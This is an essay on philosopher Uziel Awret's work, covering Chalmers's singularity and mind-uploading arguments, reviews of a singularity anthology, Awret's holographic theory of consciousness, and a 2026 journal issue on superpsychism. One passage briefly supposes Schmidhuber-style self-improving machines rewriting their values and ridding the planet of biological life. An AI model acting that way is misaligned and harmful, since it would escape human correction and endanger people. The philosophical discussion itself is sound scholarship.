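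Another philosopher, Richard Brown, took a different approach to the conceivability argument. He argued that if only biological brains can be conscious, a perfect simulation of a person, in a world that perfectly simulates our physics, would be an unconscious physical duplicate of that person. A materialist could therefore accept that zombies are possible. Chalmers replied that the simulated brain is made of silicon, not neurons, so it duplicates what the brain does without being a physical duplicate.

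Chalmers gives two arguments about personal identity that cannot both be right. In the first, a scan produces a computer copy of Dave but leaves his brain unharmed. Dave wakes up as before, the copy seems to be somebody else, and it is hard to see how destroying the brain would have turned the copy into Dave. In the second, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon each month. After 100 months it is entirely silicon, but Dave does not seem to have died in any month. If he survives that, he should survive the same process in an hour or a second, and perhaps all at once. Chalmers was unsure which argument to accept. He would hesitate before destructive uploading but would happily choose gradual uploading over an increasingly slow biological life.

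Dainton holds that a person survives as long as a stream of consciousness, or the potential for one, continues, so a person would survive gradual uploading but not destructive uploading. Blackmore thinks that nobody survives even from one moment to the next, and finds this liberating. Chalmers had some sympathy with her. He thought that if there are no deep facts about survival, special concern for one's own future is irrational, or at least not based on reason, but he found it impossible to give up. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted that anyone could survive a destructive upload, because the person would jump from one place to another without crossing the space between. Chalmers answered that Yale University could have done this when it moved to New Haven. The example shows that some objects can jump, but people may not be that kind of object.

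### Awret's own judgements

Awret's introduction mostly reports other people's views. His own main judgement is that Chalmers was the first to give a detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity. This is fair, though Chalmers said in his reply that others had already discussed all the main themes at length, often outside universities and without much rigour. He said he wanted to make the discussion more rigorous and bring it to academics. Other academics were also taking an interest, and another collection, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, has several of the same authors, including Hanson, Steinhart and Bringsjord.

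Awret also classifies the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as a Kantian, because his proposed self-improving machines can rewrite their own values. Awret applies the label even if those machines decide to rid the planet of sentient biological life, a use of the term far removed from Kant. At the end he writes that the debate about artificial intelligence goes back at least to Descartes and is "gaining a sense of urgency". The collection is only modest evidence of that urgency, since he and Chalmers had solicited many of the papers. By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 papers endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it wholeheartedly. In the introduction, Awret does not say which group he would have joined or take a position on AI policy.

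Awret also misidentifies a contributor, the writer Pamela McCorduck, as "philosopher Barbara McCorduck" when he describes her view that human values are too varied for simple constraints on an AI to work. He gives her name correctly in his list of authors.

### Reviews of the book

Cave reviewed the book favourably. The quasi-religious awe around the singularity had put him off, but he was increasingly persuaded that there were good reasons to take it seriously, and he found the disagreements about intelligence and values among the most interesting in the book. A bookseller's page on AbeBooks quotes two more reviews. Andrew Hedgecock of the *Morning Star* called the anthology "timely and provocative". The novelist Bruce Sterling, in *New Scientist*, called it "certainly the best book about the singularity", then described its authors as "valiantly grappling with ghosts". Booksellers choose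 quotations to sell books, so these two are weak evidence of how critics in general received it.

The harshest review appeared in the *Reading List* (2017) on Fourmilab, John Walker's website. The reviewer called the book a mixed bag and complained of "438 pages of philosopher word salad", mediocre copy-editing and the lack of an index. He especially disliked a chapter of Freudian speculation about Chalmers's motives, evidently Dennett's. His main objection was that philosophers are the wrong people to ask, because experiments can settle whether a singularity will happen, whether AIs will share our values and whether uploads will be conscious. He is probably right about the first two questions. But an upload without consciousness would pass every behavioural test that a conscious one passed, so it is hard to see how an experiment could settle the third.

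## Awret's holographic theory of consciousness

Awret set out his theory in two papers for the Frontiers journals, in 2019 and 2022. In *Neo-Naturalism, Conciliatory Explanations, and Spatiotemporal Surprises*, Awret (2019) argues that physics might explain why consciousness seems impossible to explain, while other gaps between sciences do not trouble us in the same way. He does not try to explain consciousness in full.

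Chalmers had recently given the name "meta-problem of consciousness" to this task of explaining, without appealing to consciousness, why we say and think that consciousness is hard to explain. When someone says "I can't believe my pain is just neurons firing", the movements of her lips and vocal cords presumably have physical causes. Scientists could in principle find those causes by ordinary methods. Doing so would not solve the hard problem, but Chalmers thought it would limit what a solution could look like.

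Awret built on the philosopher Daniel Stoljar's suggestion that zombies seem conceivable only because we are ignorant of some relevant physical facts. David Papineau had objected that physical facts are objective and experience is subjective, so it is hard to see how learning more physical facts could make zombies inconceivable. Awret replied with a more modest claim, using the familiar example of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physics of colour vision but has never left a black-and-white room. Even if physics does not teach her what red looks like, it might explain why she cannot find out from inside the room, much as Gödel used mathematics to prove that some mathematical truths have no proof within a given system.

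### Two intuitions and a story about Uri Geller

In 1714 Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts pushing one another. Awret finds two separate intuitions in this. The first is the structural mismatch problem, the apparent lack of any necessary connection between the structure of an experience and the structure of the brain state behind it. The second is that experience is not physical. If a man is conscious of three blue goats, nobody who looks inside his skull will find anything resembling them, so it is hard to believe that the image is identical to something in there. Both intuitions concern the content of experience, and Awret leaves aside the question of why having an experience feels like anything.

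He illustrates the mismatch with a story about Uri Geller, the Israeli entertainer famous for bending spoons. Geller flies to an advanced planet whose inhabitants have never discovered holography. He shines a laser through a patterned glass plate and a three-dimensional face appears. The inhabitants assume there is a physical explanation. Geller points out that nothing in the pattern looks like the face or seems to require it. Then he smashes a plate, and each fragment still produces the whole face, but less sharply.

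The inhabitants confiscate the plates and train computers on them. After a couple of months they can predict the image from a plate the computers have never analysed. Geller says this is mere correlation, so they search for the most compact rule that turns plates into images. A month later they discover the Gabor transform, the mathematics that links the two. Given the transform, the plate necessitates the image, and they fine Geller in Bitcoin.

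The story shows that people can miss a necessary connection because they lack the mathematics. It can't show that brains and experiences have such a connection, and Awret admits that it is only an analogy, since a plate and its image are both physical. He thinks neuroscience has reached the inhabitants' middle stage. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao used recordings from a few hundred neurons to work out which face a monkey was seeing, with a code that represents each face as a point in a 50-dimensional space. Awret regards this as a better correlation, but not a necessary connection. The inhabitants, however, found their transform by compressing the same data further. Awret doubts that neuroscientists could do the same, because he thinks such codes merely exploit regularities in the environment, but that seems a weak reason to turn to quantum gravity.

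### Duality as another kind of explanation

Awret nevertheless turns to quantum gravity in his later paper, *Holographic Duality and the Physics of Consciousness* (2022). He starts from Uriah Kriegel's list of ways to explain a correlation between two things, A and B.

1. One causes the other.
2. One constitutes the other, as molecules constitute a table.
3. Some third thing causes both.
4. Some third thing constitutes both.

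Kriegel matches these options to the standard theories of mind and argues that no discovery about the brain is likely to favour one over another. Telling causing from constituting would require finding a mechanism or a time delay between brain state and experience, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could detect either. Awret takes this to suggest that brain research can make a philosophical difference only if it finds a correlation that is not among these options, and he thinks physics already has one, called duality.

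Two theories are dual when they look completely different but every quantity in one translates exactly into a quantity in the other. Holographic duality, or AdS/CFT, which Juan Maldacena proposed in the late 1990s, is an example. It relates a theory of quantum fields without gravity on a boundary to a theory with gravity in the space inside, called the bulk, which has one more dimension. Awret borrows the physicist Brian Greene's image of a soup can whose surface holds a complete description of everything that happens in the soup. The extra dimension corresponds to scale, so going deeper into the bulk is like looking at the boundary in less detail. Something simple and local on one side may be composite and spread out on the other.

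In AdS/CFT neither side produces the other, unlike in ordinary holography, where the plate and laser produce the image. Awret concludes that duality fits none of Kriegel's options. The philosopher Tiziana Vistarini takes a similar view, comparing the relation between the two sides to dual-aspect theories, in which mind and matter are two aspects of one underlying reality.

This poses a dilemma for a physicalist. If the two sides are one system under two descriptions, their correlation needs no new kind of explanation, just as the correlation between water and H₂O needs none, and Awret has an unusual version of the old theory that experiences are identical to brain states. If they are really two things, the view looks less like physicalism. Awret wanted the connection to be necessary, as it is on the first reading, while keeping the strangeness of the second. In the 2022 paper he ends up describing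 the basic units as qubits, the units of quantum information, and allows that they may be "protophenomenal", which brings him closer to the panpsychists he had criticised in 2011.

### Strange metals and Susskind's shell

Quantum gravity normally concerns lengths about twenty orders of magnitude smaller than a proton, so it has no obvious connection to brains. Awret links the two through a group of copper oxides that are superconductors at low temperatures and become "strange metals" at higher ones. In a strange metal, current flows without separate electron-like particles to carry it. The electrons are entangled, which means that their individual states do not determine the state of the whole. The entanglement is so strong that the usual methods of calculation fail.

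In 2007 Sean Hartnoll, Subir Sachdev and colleagues tried another method while studying the Nernst effect, a voltage that appears at right angles to a heat flow and a magnetic field. They translated the problem into a space with one more dimension, where it became a problem about a black hole with electric and magnetic charge, and solved that instead. Awret reports that the answer agreed with experiments. Physicists have since used the method widely because it turns some intractable quantum calculations into nearly classical ones.

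This success does not show that a black hole exists anywhere in connection with a piece of copper oxide. Jan Zaanen, a physicist whom Awret quotes in support, calls holography a "mathematical machine" for computing the observable properties of such matter, a description that would be accurate even if holography were only a tool for calculation. Awret needs the inner space to be real, because a useful fiction could not contain anyone's experience.

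For this he relies on Leonard Susskind, who takes the duality literally and holds that entanglement on the boundary cannot exist without wormholes in the bulk. Susskind imagines a laboratory with a large spherical shell that works as a quantum computer. The shell's quantum state has a dual space with one more dimension. A technician who cuts a hole and climbs in would find only the ordinary interior of a sphere. To reach the dual space, she would have to become a program running on the shell.

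Awret proposes that consciousness is related to the brain as a holographic space, or bulk, is to its boundary. The brain state accompanying an experience would be a highly entangled boundary, and the experience would unfold in its bulk. This would explain why brain and experience seem to have unrelated structures, since the translation between them is so indirect. It would also explain why we don't find the goats we experience inside the skull, since they would occupy a different space. According to Closer To Truth, Awret distinguished his theory from older holographic theories of the brain, such as Karl Pribram's, which did not use the link between entanglement and the construction of space.

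Awret cites Erik Verlinde, who disagrees with Susskind. Verlinde thinks the two sides are not fully symmetric and that the extra dimension emerges from the boundary as temperature emerges from the motion of molecules. Awret replies that Susskind's position is sound and radical enough to explain the intuition. That is a reason to hope the position is true, but it isn't evidence about copper oxides or shells. In 2019 Awret had been more cautious and wrote that the principle's significance for what exists was "still not clear".

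The inner space is also less private than it looks. A dictionary translates between the boundary and the bulk, so a scientist who knew everything about the boundary could in principle work out everything in the bulk without entering it. Awret suggests in a footnote that the calculation would be tractable only from inside, which may explain why we could never do it in practice. But people usually claim that their pains are private in a stronger sense than being too hard to calculate.

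### Could a brain do this?

Awret's favourite candidate for the boundary was the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons that he had already mentioned in Stockholm. If it contained many entangled electrons that a suitable two-dimensional theory could describe, it would have a three-dimensional dual. However, the claustrum is far thicker than the layers in which the relevant electrons in a copper oxide move. Those layers are about an atom thick, while even a tenth of a millimetre of brain tissue is hundreds of thousands of atoms deep.

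A more general objection is that brains are warm and wet, and entanglement is fragile. Collisions with the surroundings tend to destroy it, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that quantum superpositions in neurons, and in the protein tubes inside them, would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neural processes take from a thousandth to a tenth of a second, so even the longest-lived superpositions would be ten billion times too short for the fastest of them.

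Scott Hagan, Stuart Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of state. They calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds for microtubules, and thought that ordered water and metabolic energy might extend it. Without those effects, it is still ten times shorter than the fastest neural processes.

Neither calculation was about entangled electrons in the claustrum, so neither refutes Awret directly, but both show how much he had to prove. He acknowledged that it is hard enough to establish any non-trivial quantum effect in living tissue at room temperature, and called the link between strange metals and brains a useful thought experiment. He did not estimate how long his own entangled states would last.

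Heat alone may not rule this out, since some copper oxides behave as strange metals well above room temperature. But strange metals reach thermal equilibrium about as fast as quantum mechanics allows, which at body temperature takes roughly 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Entanglement can survive that, but any local pattern quickly spreads through the whole system, so a strange metal seems poorly suited to holding a steady picture of three goats. Awret could answer that holographic systems behave like error-correcting codes, though nobody has found such a code in a brain. These codes store information across the whole system, so damage to one part does not erase it, much as each of Geller's fragments still showed the face.

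To support the theory, experimenters would have to find strange-metal behaviour in the smallest brain system that suffices for an experience, with entanglement that lasts as long as experiences do. It would also help if the entanglement disappeared under anaesthesia and returned on waking. For the structural mismatch problem, Awret also wanted a mathematical transform that recovers the structure of what a person perceives from the state of that system. He did not describe an experiment to look for any of this in a living brain. According to Closer To Truth, he expected physicists to be able to create small holographic spaces in the laboratory within about 20 years, with fewer than 10,000 qubits. Doing so would bear on Susskind's claims but not on whether brains also create such spaces.

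### Speech and zombies

If the theory is right, when a woman says "that hurts", non-conscious physical processes on the boundary side move her vocal cords, while in the inner space her pain causes the corresponding report. Awret compares the two sides to films running in parallel, where a frame can affect later frames of its own film but never the other film. The two sides necessarily stay in step because they carry the same information.

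This answers the worry that she might be right about her pain only by luck. But the sound that reaches a listener belongs to the boundary side, so her pain did not cause it. Most people who want consciousness to have effects want more than a guarantee that it always accompanies the processes that have them. Awret could say that the pain and the boundary process are the same thing, but that would return him to the ordinary identity theory.

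*Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025) defends the rival view that purely experiential sources can produce physical effects, through the indeterminism of quantum mechanics. This view also has a drawback. Awret had argued that if experience could flip an electron's spin, brain measurements during conscious reports should reveal an influence that physics does not predict, and he did not expect anyone to find one soon. Still, the 2025 paper's proposal and Awret's theory depend on a similar discovery, of entangled states that matter to the nervous system.

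In 2019 Awret claimed only that the right physics would make zombies "highly unlikely", not impossible. A reviewer of the 2022 paper insisted that this was not enough to defend physicalism, and Awret agreed. (He wrote "undermine", but he must have meant "defend".) The conceivability argument requires only that zombies be possible, however improbable. Awret conceded that "holographic zombies", which have the entangled boundary and its inner space but no experience, remain conceivable, and that the hard problem therefore remains.

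He still thought that they would threaten physicalism less, because the argument assumes complete physical knowledge, and if some physical facts are inaccessible to us, we cannot use speculation about them against physicalism. But the argument is about all the physical facts, whether or not anyone can measure them. If the inner space is physical, a zombie's complete description already includes it, and one can still ask why anything is felt there. Awret's better point is that a mechanism for private spaces might offer a clue to why experience exists. He argued that consciousness is hidden from others and open to itself, and that two features this strange probably come from one mechanism. This is a reasonable guide to where to look, though something can be hidden from others without having access to itself, as a locked diary is.

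### Honest machines

Awret thought a fruitful way to solve the meta-problem would be to show that a "smart enough" and honest AI would probably report being conscious, and being puzzled by it, without being conscious. Honesty matters because we would learn nothing about where such reports come from if the machine merely copied human talk. If he is right, a machine's sincere claim to be conscious is not good evidence that it is.

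This is a problem for the holographic theory, because if ordinary computation can produce the same reports and puzzlement, we may not need an inner space to explain ours. Awret replied that a solution from ordinary computing would probably not help with the hard problem, while a physical one might, which is a good reason to hope his solution is true.

He also held that the right quantum computer could generate the proposed physics but that no computer could simulate it. An ordinary computer might calculate what an entangled system does, but because it isn't similarly entangled, it would have no inner space. A perfect simulation of a brain on ordinary hardware would therefore lack what Awret thought consciousness might require. On this theory, a person might well lose consciousness during gradual uploading, contrary to what Chalmers argued.

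### The 2026 issue on superpsychism

The last issue Awret edited for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* was about a different theory that uses some of the same physics. Its main paper, "Superpsychism", was by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who had written about uploading for the singularity project, and the data scientist Mark Bailey. They had described it in advance as a target paper, so Awret was repeating the format he had used in 2012. The issue included at least one reply, by Baron and Eskens. It is unclear who else replied or whether Awret wrote an introduction.

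Schneider had once argued against panpsychism in Scientific American's *Spacetime Emergence, Panpsychism and the Nature of Consciousness*, asking how experience could arise from timeless, non-spatial ingredients. Kastrup (2018) reports in *Idealism and emergent spacetime* that she thought "timeless experience is an oxymoron". If time emerges from something more basic, then experience, which needs time, cannot be basic.

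The new theory seems to avoid this by giving the basic level something like time. Schneider and Bailey (2025), in *The Prototime Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, begin with entangled particles, whose measured properties match across any distance. They assume that the link is causal, which they admit is controversial. Because such an influence would have to travel faster than light within spacetime, they place it in "prototime", an extra dimension or parameter without distance or direction, from which spacetime emerges. Nobody could use the influence to send a message. They present the idea as tentative and argue for it on the grounds that it makes sense of quantum puzzles such as superposition. Standard quantum mechanics already predicts these effects, so the case depends on whether prototime makes them clearer.

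Baron and Eskens (2026) argue in *What Could Prototime Be?* that prototime is simply time. They suggest interpreting it instead in terms of what is possible. This might remove the oddity of a second kind of time, but it might also revive Schneider's old objection, since it is not obvious that an experience could happen in a structure of possibilities.

Superpsychism adds consciousness to this picture. According to Closer To Truth's *Schneider and Bailey’s Entangled Superpsychism*, it is the view that the fundamental level has a more advanced consciousness than anything in spacetime, because its entangled structure is perfectly coherent and unified. Unlike cosmopsychism, which attributes consciousness to the universe as a whole, superpsychism places the highest form beneath spacetime. Schneider and Bailey warn against concluding that we live in the mind of a God. The step from coherence to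 consciousness is weak and leaves the same gap that Awret left open, because physicists can describe a perfectly coherent system completely without mentioning experience.

Awret, too, had written in 2019 about "prototemporal" states from which ordinary time might emerge, so his interest in the paper is understandable. But he used them to ask how a brain could come to have a private inner world, whereas Schneider and Bailey hold that the richest consciousness exists before any brain does and that ours is a lesser kind. Awret's theory requires a rare kind of entanglement in a particular piece of tissue, so experimenters could one day test it by looking for that entanglement.
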